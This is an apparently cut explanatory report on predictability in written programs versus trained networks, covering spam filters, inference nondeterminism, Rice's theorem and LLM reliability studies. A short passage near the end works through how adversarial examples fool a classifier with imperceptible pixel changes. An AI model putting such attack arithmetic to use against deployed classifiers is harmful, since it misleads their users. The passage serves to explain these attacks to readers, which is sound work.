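# Should predictability be given up for power? Deep learning compared with written programs

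## How a written program differs from a trained network

Deep learning is a way of making software without writing down the rules it follows. People build a large adjustable formula, called a neural network, and a computer tunes the numbers in it until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. Software made this way recognises faces, translates between languages, plays Go better than any person and writes computer code. Programmers spent decades trying to do such things with rules they wrote themselves, and the results were mostly much worse. But the people who train a network cannot tell from its numbers how it works, or foresee everything it will do.

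This report covers two disputes. The first is whether people should accept less predictability in return for more power. Predictability is how well a given observer can say in advance what a system will do, or whether it will succeed, and power is the range and difficulty of the tasks it does well. The second dispute is whether anyone should presume machines to be predictable at all. Both depend on what a programmer does and what a trainer does. Filtering spam is a task small enough to do in full both by writing a program and by training a network.

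### A filter written by hand

A programmer might write three rules, which the computer tries in order until one applies:

1. If the sender is in the user's address book, deliver the message.
2. If the word "free" occurs twice or more, put the message in the spam folder.
3. Deliver everything else.

A written program is software whose rules were written as code by a person or by a tool following a person's rules. One example is a spam filter that sends a message to the spam folder if it comes from a stranger and contains the word "free". This filter is poor because it would catch a stranger's newsletter about free software and miss any fraud that avoids the word. But anyone who can read the code can work out where a given message will go, and why.

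Cotra (2021) points out in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* that a person has to understand in detail how to do a task before they can write a program for it. This is already a difficulty with spam, because most people recognise it at a glance but would struggle to list the features they recognise it by, and it makes writing a program to tell a beagle from a corgi in a photograph hopeless.

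### The same filter, trained

The second filter uses the same two facts about a message and no rules. Let x₁ be the number of times "free" occurs, and let x₂ be 1 if the sender is in the address book and 0 if not. The model computes a score,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

and turns it into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The trainer treats p as the probability that the message is spam, and anything above 0.5 goes to the spam folder. The adjustable numbers w₁ and w₂ are weights; b, the bias, is a third adjustable number that shifts every score up or down. Statisticians call this logistic regression, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce text classification with it.

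To set the three numbers, the trainer collects messages that people have already labelled, with y = 1 for spam and y = 0 for wanted mail. She also needs an objective, a formula that measures how well the model is doing. The usual one is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the objective: how fast it would rise if that weight rose a little. The slope with respect to the score comes out as y − p, and the score changes with each weight at the rate of that weight's input, so the slope for a weight is (y − p)x. Training moves every weight a small step along its slope. Boyd-Graber, in *Stocastic Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, a set of lecture slides, gives the resulting rule:

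new weight = old weight + rate × (y − p) × x.

The full list of slopes is called the gradient. Most textbooks flip the sign and describe the same step as going down an error instead of up a score, which is why the method is called gradient descent.

All three numbers start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first example is spam from a stranger in which "free" occurs three times, so x₁ = 3, x₂ = 0 and y = 1. The score is 0, so the probability p is 0.5 and the error y − p is 0.5. The weight on "free" therefore rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15. The weight on known senders stays at zero because x₂ is zero. The bias, which works like a weight on an input that is always 1, rises by 0.05. The model now gives the same message a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62.

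The next update uses a friend's message, "are you free on Sunday?", with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 0. The new numbers wrongly give it a spam probability of 0.55, so the same rule lowers w₁ to 0.095, w₂ to −0.055 and b to −0.005. Its probability falls to 0.51, still just above the 0.5 cutoff. The earlier spam message is unchanged, but its probability drops from 0.62 back to 0.57 because every example adjusts the same few numbers.

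Suppose that after many thousands of steps the numbers settle at w₁ = 1.2, w₂ = −4.5 and b = −2. A stranger's message scores −0.8 with one "free" and 0.4 with two, so two are enough to send it to the spam folder. This is the programmer's second rule, which the model has reached by arithmetic. A friend's message stays out of the spam folder with up to five uses of the word, but at six its score turns positive and it is marked as spam. Nobody wrote or asked for that last rule, but with only three numbers in the model, a reader can still work it out by hand.

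### From three numbers to billions

A neural network stacks many such units. Cotra's smallest example computes two different weighted sums of three inputs, using six weights. It replaces any negative sum with zero, then computes two weighted sums of the results, using four more weights. Without the replacement step, the two layers could do no more than a single layer of weighted sums. Networks in practical use repeat this pattern through dozens or hundreds of layers, and Cotra put the largest in 2021 at hundreds of billions of weights.

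A trained network can take almost anything as input once someone has turned it into a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, the squares of a chessboard, or the letters of an email. A language model chooses among labels, as a spam filter does, but it has many more of them, one for each word or piece of a word that might come next.

Training still adjusts the weights in small steps along the slopes, though the slope for a weight deep in the stack depends on all the layers above it. Backpropagation computes every slope in one sweep from the output back to the input. Cotra compares this to trying every possible direction at once, whereas a cruder search would test a few random changes and keep the best.

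In the small filter, a person decided that the word "free" was worth counting, whereas a large network receives the raw text and its weights determine what it picks out. People choose less of the large network's design by hand, so they can name less of it in advance.

### What each maker knows

The programmer of the first filter knows its rules because she chose them. In a large program, no one person keeps all the rules in mind. But Petricek (2020) argues in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* that it should still be possible to find someone who knows, or once knew, why a given line is there, whereas explaining a single weight would require going back through the entire course of training. More recently, code generation by language models has complicated this difference. *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers* (2026) describes it as central to automating software work.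 Someone who accepts a thousand lines from such a model may have a program that nobody has read, although any programmer could read it.

The person who trains a network knows different things from a programmer. According to the lecture slides *Logistic Regression*, she must supply labelled examples, a way of representing each input as numbers, the form of the function, the objective, and the procedure that improves it. For a network, the form of the function is the architecture, meaning how many layers there are and how they connect. She does not choose the rules that training produces. *Software 2.0* (Karpathy, 2017), the essay that made the contrast famous, calls the examples and the architecture the new source code, which training "compiles" into a finished network. The comparison describes the division of labour better than it describes what people know. A compiler must preserve the meaning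 of rules that someone wrote, but a set of labelled emails contains no such rules, and many different settings of the weights would fit it equally well. The trainer does not always know her data either. Karpathy warns that networks can silently take on biases from training sets with millions of examples, too many for anyone to examine properly.

A 2023 essay in *Communications of the ACM* argues that a network is a white box because we know exactly what calculations it performs, and that it looks mysterious only because the results do not fit familiar concepts. The essay is right about the calculations. But someone who trains a spam filter with a billion weights can know every multiplication in it and still be unable to predict which friends' messages it will mark as spam, whereas the programmer who wrote the three rules can predict this for that filter.

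### Running, changing, debugging and checking

Petricek borrows from the physicist Percy Bridgman the idea that a concept amounts to the operations people use in working with it, and compares programs and networks one operation at a time. On running them he finds little to tell apart. Both take an input, carry out a long sequence of instructions and return an output, and either can do so with exact repeatability. Karpathy even finds the network more regular, because a typical one does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, needs the same memory each time and is almost certain never to fall into an endless loop. (A language model that produces its answer word by word is less tidy, since a longer answer takes more steps.)

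Programs and networks also differ in how they are changed. If the programmer raises the threshold in her second rule from two to three, she knows that strangers' messages with exactly two uses of "free" will now get through and that nothing else will change. A network has no such line to edit, so a trainer who dislikes a result adds more labelled examples of the hard case, as Karpathy describes, and trains again, which may change every weight. In the two updates above, correcting the result for the friend's message weakened the verdict on the spam. In return, the trainer gets a flexibility that programmers lack. In Karpathy's example, a trainer whose network runs too slowly can remove half its channels and retrain it, after which it runs twice as fast but works slightly worse.

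A third method has since spread. Trencseni's *Karpathy* (2025) summarises a later talk in which Karpathy added "Software 3.0", where people steer a language model by writing a request in English. The request looks like a rule, but the network's response still depends on weights that nobody chose.

Debugging means finding out why a system went wrong. When the written filter buries a friend's message, the programmer follows the message through the rules and might find that the friend has a new address that is missing from the address book. *Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Computing Education* (2021) contrasts this line-by-line tracing with repairing a trained model, which is done by trial and error with settings and inputs. Children who had built a mood-recognition system found it brittle when they tried it in a different place with a different background, though no line of code was at fault.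 The literature review *Software engineering for artificial intelligence and machine learning software* (2020) lists four possible sources of a fault: the training data, the program code, the environment in which the system runs and the outside frameworks it relies on.

Checking a system requires a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. One example is that no message from an address in the address book ever goes to the spam folder. The proof for the written filter takes one line, because its first rule delivers all such messages before any other rule applies. A little algebra shows that the three-number model violates the specification at the sixth "free". Petricek says that for a deep network, one can verify that the machine multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but proving anything about what the network does is tricky.

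Testing is the usual fallback, but it requires an oracle, a way to tell what the right output would have been. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) observes that software testers usually assume they have one, while testers of trained models often have to use substitutes. One substitute is to check relations between outputs. For example, adding a blank line to the end of an email should not change the verdict, whatever the right verdict is.

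Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that less of this is new than it seems. They agree that trained components lack specifications and that this upsets how engineers divide, reuse and test systems. But they point out that engineers have always worked with weak or wrong specifications and with parts that interacted unexpectedly. The spam example partly supports their view. The written filter meets its specification perfectly but is still bad at stopping spam, because no one has an exact statement of what spam is. The trainer uses labelled examples in place of that statement, while the programmer can still prove the narrow things she can state.

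### The two claims

The first claim is that people should accept a trained network where it does a worthwhile task much better than any program they can write, even though its makers cannot fully understand why it behaves as it does or predict everything it will do. Karpathy describes the choice as between a 90 per cent accurate model that people understand and a 99 per cent accurate model that they don't.

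The claim that predictability should be given up for power combines a factual claim, that no one can have the power without the loss, with a value judgment, that the power is worth the loss. Someone could accept the factual claim and reject the judgment, or think the trade worthwhile but unnecessary. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn defends something close to the factual claim, arguing that any system that predicted human text as well as large language models do would be about as hard to read, because the difficulty comes from the breadth of what people write about and not from the use of networks. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* traces both the power and the weakness of a network to its being a big curve fitted to a large dataset, which makes it easy to train and enlarge but poor at adapting to novelty.

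The second claim is that nobody should presume machines to be predictable. This could reject either of two presumptions. One is descriptive, that machines normally are predictable. *Characterizing machine learning process* (2018) makes this presumption when it contrasts trained models with traditional applications, which it calls deterministic and "always accurate barring defects". Evidence about how real machines behave can count for or against it. The other is normative, that machines ought to be predictable unless someone can justify an exception. A record of surprising machines does not refute this, just as a record of broken promises does not show that promises aren't binding. So a person may believe that most large programs surprise their makers and still demand predictability from a braking system, or may think ordinary software quite predictable and see no reason to require the same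 of a program that suggests films.

The normative reading also determines who has the burden of proof. If the presumption stands, the first claim is a request for an exception, and anyone who wants to use an unpredictable network must show that its power justifies one. Without the presumption, unpredictability is one drawback among others to weigh against the network's benefits, and neither side has a special burden.

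## Determinism: why exact repetition does not make a system predictable

A system is deterministic if the same input and the same starting state always give the same output. Written programs and trained networks can both run with exact repeatability, as Petricek noted, so determinism does not distinguish them. A network's weights stay fixed once training has ended, so a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, is in principle a fixed function.

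*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that, in tests on real hardware, repeated runs of the same model on the same input matched to the last bit, as long as the type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of the model between chips stayed the same. Yet people who ask a chatbot the same question twice usually get two different answers.

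### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model's forward pass ends with a score for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a number that the user or the provider chooses. It then samples: it picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.73. At 0.5 it has 0.88, and at 2 only 0.62. As the temperature falls towards zero the probability approaches 1, and at zero the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

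Even the random picks usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic formula that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the seed counts as part of the input, the system is deterministic again, at least in theory. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the variation that a seed controls from numerical variation, which persists when the seed is fixed or the temperature is zero.

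The numerical kind comes from rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a network in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent, and they round after each operation. In the common 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰ back. The order of addition therefore changes the answer:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

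0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 can get lost. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published this example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. The company also added up eight numbers 10,000 times, shuffling them each time, and got 102 different totals, all tiny, although the true sum is zero.

A large network adds up thousands of products at a time, so the order matters there too. The order changes with the number of requests the server is handling. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes because that is faster. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips, which do thousands of additions in parallel and might combine them in whatever order they happen to finish. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is mostly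 wrong by repeating one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip and getting identical results every time.

Whether the system is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as its input. It is deterministic for the operator, who can see every request in the batch, but not for a single user, whose output can also depend on other people's requests. In some models, those requests can affect more than rounding. *DiFR* (2025) points out that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, may limit how many tokens each sub-network can take, so one user's text can affect which sub-networks process another's.

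To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the company replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

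Rounding errors change a word only when two candidates have nearly equal scores, which is uncommon. But the model reads its own earlier words, so one change leads to others. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged almost immediately after the first difference. How much this matters depends on the task. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of load. The wording changed on 790 and the final answer on 33, while overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. A pupil with one of those 33 problems could therefore get a different answer at a busier time of day.

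### What exact repetition costs

The first fixes made servers slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a server that normally produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds took 55 with the new routines and 42 after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used serving program. Gond and colleagues found that when just one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang ran the whole batch through the slow routines, which cut output by more than half, from 931 tokens a second to 415.

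Their own remedy lets the server write quickly and then recheck its tokens in groups of a fixed size, discarding any that do not match. With one such request in eleven, it produced 911 tokens a second. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already add in a consistent order, and that the trouble comes from the server switching between routines as the batch changes. They held the few values that control the switching constant. By their measurements, each token then took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as on an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. These figures assume that the operator has tuned the values to the expected traffic. In one test, values tuned for a different kind of traffic made the server about four times slower.

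Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 93.5 to 94.2 per cent with the values fixed, about the same as when they were not fixed. If the main complaint against trained networks were that their outputs are not exactly repeatable, their makers could solve this with a modest loss of speed and no measurable loss of ability.

### Written programs that do not repeat themselves

Written programs can also vary from run to run. Suppose the programmer of the spam filter adds a line that counts blocked messages, and two pieces of spam arrive at the same moment. Two copies of the filter read the counter, which stands at 41. Each adds one and writes back 42. The counter should show 43, and it would have if one copy had been a fraction of a second slower. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of events that the program does not control. Every line does what the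 programmer meant, and she could run the filter for months without seeing the fault.

Careful review and testing do not always find these faults. The computer scientist Edward Lee describes code at the centre of Ptolemy II, a software project at Berkeley, that had passed design and code reviews and had tests covering every line. After four years of use, it froze during a demonstration on April 26, 2004. The cause was a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for one another to finish. Like a race condition, a deadlock can depend on timing. In *The Problem with Threads*, Lee argues that programmers should abandon the usual method of running several strands of a program at once. He accepts nondeterminism only where a program needs it, and wants it to be explicit.

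The consequences can be much larger than a frozen demonstration. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made its database service DynamoDB unreachable in one region. AWS traced the fault to a race condition in the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address directory. The race left the region's entry empty, and the automatic system failed to repair it. InfoQ (2025) reported that other services relying on DynamoDB, including the one that starts new virtual servers, also failed.

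### Exact rules and unpredictable results

Someone who removes all of this variation, so that the system repeats itself perfectly, may still be unable to predict what it will do, even with its complete code or all its weights.

The oldest proof of this is Alan Turing's from 1936, which showed that no general method can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. The usual modern version supposes that such a method exists, as a program H. Someone can then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when given its own code. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own code, it therefore loops forever if H outputs that D finishes, and stops if H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

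Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost everything else that one might ask about a program's behaviour. Take the specification that a filter delivers every message from a known sender, and suppose that a checker could decide, for any program at all, whether it meets this specification. Pick any program P and input x, and build a new filter that first runs P on x, ignores the result and then applies the three handwritten rules. If P finishes, the new filter behaves just like the old one and meets the specification. If P runs for ever, the new filter never delivers anything. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Turing proved that no method can do this in general. The same construction works for any property of a program's input and output that some programs have and others lack. (Where a program that never finishes would have the property, the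 argument uses the opposite property.)

Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, as in the one-line proof about the written filter. People who certify software rely on this, and restrict how programmers may write it to keep such proofs and checks manageable. The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, and if its inputs have a maximum length, someone could in principle settle any question about its behavior by trying every input. But even using only lower-case letters and spaces, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, far too many to try.

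A rule can also be simple enough for a child to follow and still have results that are hard to predict. Start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep repeating this with the result. From 26 the sequence reaches 1 in 10 steps, but from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Computers have confirmed this for every number up to at least 2⁶⁸, but nobody has proved it. Anyone can read the whole rule, so the difficulty cannot come from unreadable code.

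Determinism has the advantage that anyone with a copy of the system can run it first and see what happens. This works for a spam filter and a message that has already arrived, but it helps less with the messages that people will send next year. Running a copy also takes about as long as running the original, which may be too long, and if the original never finishes, the copy won't either.

Prediction is also difficult when the input is a measurement. Take the rule x → 4x(1 − x), where x is between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.3, it always gives 0.84, then 0.5376, and so on. Suppose the true starting value is 0.3000001, so the measurement is wrong by 10⁻⁷. The first three steps multiply this error by about 1.6, 2.7 and 0.3, so it can shrink as well as grow. The overall growth is easier to see if x is written as sin²(πθ). The identity 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ) then turns the rule into θ →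 2θ, so an error in θ doubles at each step. After n steps, an error of 10⁻⁷ in θ has become 2ⁿ × 10⁻⁷, which reaches 1 when n = log₂(10⁷), or about 23, and the forecast is then useless. Measuring the starting value ten million times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about another 23 steps.

Mathematicians call such systems chaotic, and a language model can behave like one if its output goes straight back in as input. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, built such a loop, feeding a model the average of its possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. Depending on the settings, the loop either settled into repeating text or wandered chaotically. Regrouping the requests into different batches, which introduces tiny differences in rounding, changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but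 only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Jones says that ordinary text generation, where the text keeps growing, is a different system. But Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found a similar sensitivity inside a single forward pass, where most tiny changes to the input had no effect but a few caused sudden jumps in the model's internal numbers.

### A random test with a known error rate

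Determinism is not necessary for prediction either. The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find large prime numbers, makes random choices, but its users know in advance how reliable it is.

To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, with d odd. It picks a random number a, called a base, between 2 and n − 2, and computes the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round. Otherwise the program squares the remainder up to s − 1 times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, and n passes if any result is n − 1. If none is, n is certainly composite, meaning that it has smaller factors. A prime passes every round. A composite number sometimes passes too, but Michael Rabin proved that this happens for at most a quarter of the bases.

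If n is 221, which is 13 × 17, then n − 1 = 220 = 2² × 55, so s is 2 and d is 55. With base 174, the first remainder is 47, and squaring that gives a remainder of 220, which is n − 1, so 221 wrongly passes. With base 137, the remainders are 188 and 205, neither of which is 1 or 220, so the test correctly finds that 221 is composite. Only 4 of the 218 possible bases give the wrong answer, far fewer than a quarter.

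Since each round uses a fresh random base, a composite number passes k rounds with a probability of at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 20 rounds this is less than one in a trillion. We can therefore put a limit on how often the program will be wrong without knowing which bases it will pick. Removing the randomness can make the test worse, because if the program always used the same few bases, someone who knew them could construct a composite number that passes every time.

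A language model's random choices may still do harm. The Miller–Rabin guarantee rests on a proof about how many bases are misleading, but nobody has proved how often sampling from a language model produces a false or dangerous answer. Both should be judged by how well an observer can foresee the results that matter to her, which has to be measured separately from determinism.

### Replay, debugging and audit

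Determinism is still useful, chiefly for investigating a result afterwards. If a spam filter sends a friend's message to spam, its trainer can run it again and get the same verdict. She can then delete one "free", rerun the filter and attribute any change to that word. With a language model on an ordinary server, the verdict might have changed because of the server's load. Gond and colleagues say that evaluations, safety audits and regression tests, which check that an update has not broken anything, need exact repetition, while creative writing often benefits from variety. A random system can offer much the same benefit if it records its random choices. For example, anyone with a log of the bases used in a Miller–Rabin test can repeat the test exactly.

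Exact repetition helps with debugging because engineers can reproduce a fault whenever they need to study it. Race conditions are hard to fix largely because the fault often disappears when someone runs the program again. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-independent, deterministic routines for its V4 model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) names debugging as one of their uses. Exact agreement between two programs can also prevent training failures. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to favour answers that earn a reward. The two often run on different software, which rounds numbers slightly differently. When Xin and colleagues trained a small model with this mismatch, its average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. With identical arithmetic on both sides, training stayed stable and the reward reached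 0.843.

When a model's output repeats exactly, an auditor can check a provider's record by running the model once on a recorded request and seeing whether the output is identical, as *DiFR* describes. If it is, the record is consistent with the model the provider claims to have used. But the method of Xin and colleagues guarantees a match only if the model, hardware, software and fixed values are the same, so the auditor needs the provider's whole set-up as well as its weights. On different equipment, rounding alone could make an accurate record fail the check.

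## Predictability: what can be foretold, by whom and how well

Someone about to send a question to a language model could try to predict the exact words of the answer, whether it will be right, or how many of the next thousand answers will be right. Predicting the exact words is nearly hopeless, but predicting the number of right answers is often easy. Who is predicting also matters. The company that runs the model can consult records of earlier answers, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run a copy first, but a person typing into a website can do neither. Predictability therefore depends on what is being predicted, who is predicting it, and how much time, data and computing power they can use.

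### A score for unpredictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this into a formal definition. In its simplest form, the question is whether a system will succeed at a task. Let v be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A predictor f is any rule that takes the known features of the situation, x, and returns a probability of success, f(x). The observer's budget limits which predictors she can build and run. The system's unpredictability for her is the average penalty that remains when she uses the best predictor she can afford:

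Q = min E[(f(x) − v)²],

where E is the average over the situations she will meet, and min picks the best f within her budget. This squared penalty is called the Brier score. A perfect predictor scores 0, and someone who answers "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25.

Part of Q may come from real randomness. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best prediction is 0.7, and the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. No budget can reduce that penalty. The rest of Q comes from what the observer does not know or cannot compute. For a deterministic system, some predictor brings Q to zero, but it may exceed her budget.

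The paper illustrates the role of knowledge with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. The first car's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and the second's on how foggy it is. Two more depend on both, and the last two follow no simple pattern in either. A passenger with a map and a weather forecast can decide when to trust the first four cars, but can only guess about the last two.

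The same effect appeared in results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. A predictor that used only the overall success rate had a Brier score of 0.248, hardly better than always predicting 50 per cent. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176. Adding the size of the reward, its distance and one coordinate of its position lowered it further, to 0.154.

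The paper points out that a system that always fails is fully predictable by this definition, as is one that always succeeds. A low Q is therefore not by itself a reason to choose a system. The paper still argues that the field should put predictability ahead of performance, and it suggests plotting systems on both scales and keeping those that no other system beats on both. More than one system may remain. In the Animal-AI competition, the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. The paper suggests that Juohmaru could be the better choice, but that depends on how serious a failure is and what the user can do with a warning.

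### Two filters

Suppose 1,000 emails arrive, 900 in English and 100 in Portuguese. Filter A puts 50 of them in the wrong folder, and nothing about a message shows whether it will be one of the 50. Filter B gets 90 wrong, of which 80 are in Portuguese and 10 in English. A is 95 per cent accurate and B 91 per cent.

An observer who knows only these averages should predict 0.95 for every message that goes through A, which gives a penalty of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Her penalty for B is 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.082, so she finds B less predictable as well as less accurate. A second observer, who can tell Portuguese from English, gives B a 20 per cent chance of success on Portuguese messages and a 99 per cent chance on English ones, which lowers her penalty for B to 0.026. Knowing the language doesn't help her predict A, so she finds B more predictable.

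If she has time to check 100 messages by hand, she can check the Portuguese ones, which leaves only 10 of B's errors. Checking any 100 of A's messages would leave about 45 of A's errors. But if nobody has time to check, A makes 40 fewer errors than B.

Researchers have used this approach with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on data-reformatting tasks. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes how they trained a small separate model to estimate GPT-3's chance of success on each request before running it, then dropped every request with an estimated chance below 1 per cent. This avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers, so the share answered correctly rose from 55.2 per cent of all requests to 69.2 per cent of those that remained.

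### Predicting behaviour and predicting success

These examples all concern predicting whether a system will succeed, which is different from predicting what it will do. We can predict perfectly what a program that labels every photograph "beagle" will do. But to predict when it will be right, an observer has to tell beagles from corgis herself, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve. Likewise, only someone who can recognise spam can predict when the three-rule filter will choose the right folder.

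Conversely, a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants to know in advance whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid offending anyone, but not its exact words. If it already knew those, it wouldn't need the model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* focuses on predictions of success, and warns that simplifying a system may make its behaviour easier to predict but not its failures. Someone who replaces a trained network with a short written program is therefore certain to gain predictable behaviour, but has to measure whether she also gains predictable success.

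### Averages and single answers

The people who train language models can predict one thing well before a model even exists. This is its loss, the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss on text outside the training set follows a power law, now known as a scaling law. For computing power C, it has the form

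L = a × C^(−k),

and similar laws hold for the size of the model and the amount of data. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, so trainers can fit it to small, cheap models and extend it to a large one. If k were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89.

The loss doesn't determine which answers will be wrong. Imagine a test of two questions, each with two possible answers, where a model picks whichever answer it gives the higher probability. One model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.4. Their losses are equal, because 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.9 × 0.4 are both 0.36, but the first model gets both questions right and the second model gets the second question wrong. A third model with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 would have the same loss but get the first question wrong.

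Users could manage without predictions for single answers if models failed only on questions people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether models fail this way. They gave 32 models from 2020 to 2023 five kinds of task: additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about nearby cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging a list. They worded each kind of task in 15 ways. One group of people judged how hard the items were, and the researchers used these judgements to place every item on a scale of expected human failure from 0 to 100. A second group judged whether the models' answers were correct.

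Models made more errors on items that people found harder, so human judgements of difficulty partly predicted where models would fail. But models also failed on easy items. The researchers describe how a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed when the user types "3913 + 92 =". No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60 per cent correct even on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. The one exception to the failures on easy items was in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

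The newer models were also less likely to decline to answer. The earliest ones often produced text that didn't answer the question, which made the failure obvious, whereas GPT-4 nearly always gave a plausible answer, right or wrong. The human judges often accepted wrong answers, and were dependable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. The study's title is harsher than its results, since the newer models were also right more often and less sensitive to wording.

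All of these models are old, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same faults in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. But these models also date from 2024, and selected examples cannot show how common a fault is.

### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, give two reasons why a network can surprise people even after its weights are fixed. Its training data may have included too few examples of some kinds of input, or the network may have fitted its training examples so closely that it does badly on anything else. In both cases, a tiny change in the input can cause a sudden change in the output. An attacker can exploit this with an adversarial example, which is an input altered to make a network go wrong.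 People usually don't notice the alteration, which can be as slight as faint noise added to a photograph.

Invisible changes to an image can add up to a large change in a model's output, even if the model has only a single layer. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, by a total of 150,528 × 0.01/255 = 5.9. This turns a score of −3 (a probability of 5 per cent) into 2.9 (95 per cent). Changes in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.015.

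Deep networks are not this simple, but an attacker who has the weights can use backpropagation to find which way to change each pixel. A tester could therefore add random noise to thousands of photographs, see no change in the results, and still not know what an attacker could do. The formula for Q averages over the situations the observer expects, but an opponent can choose others.

### Agents from 2024 to 2026

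More recent evidence comes from agents, systems that let a language model take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests were 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because those contained errors. The agents attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded.

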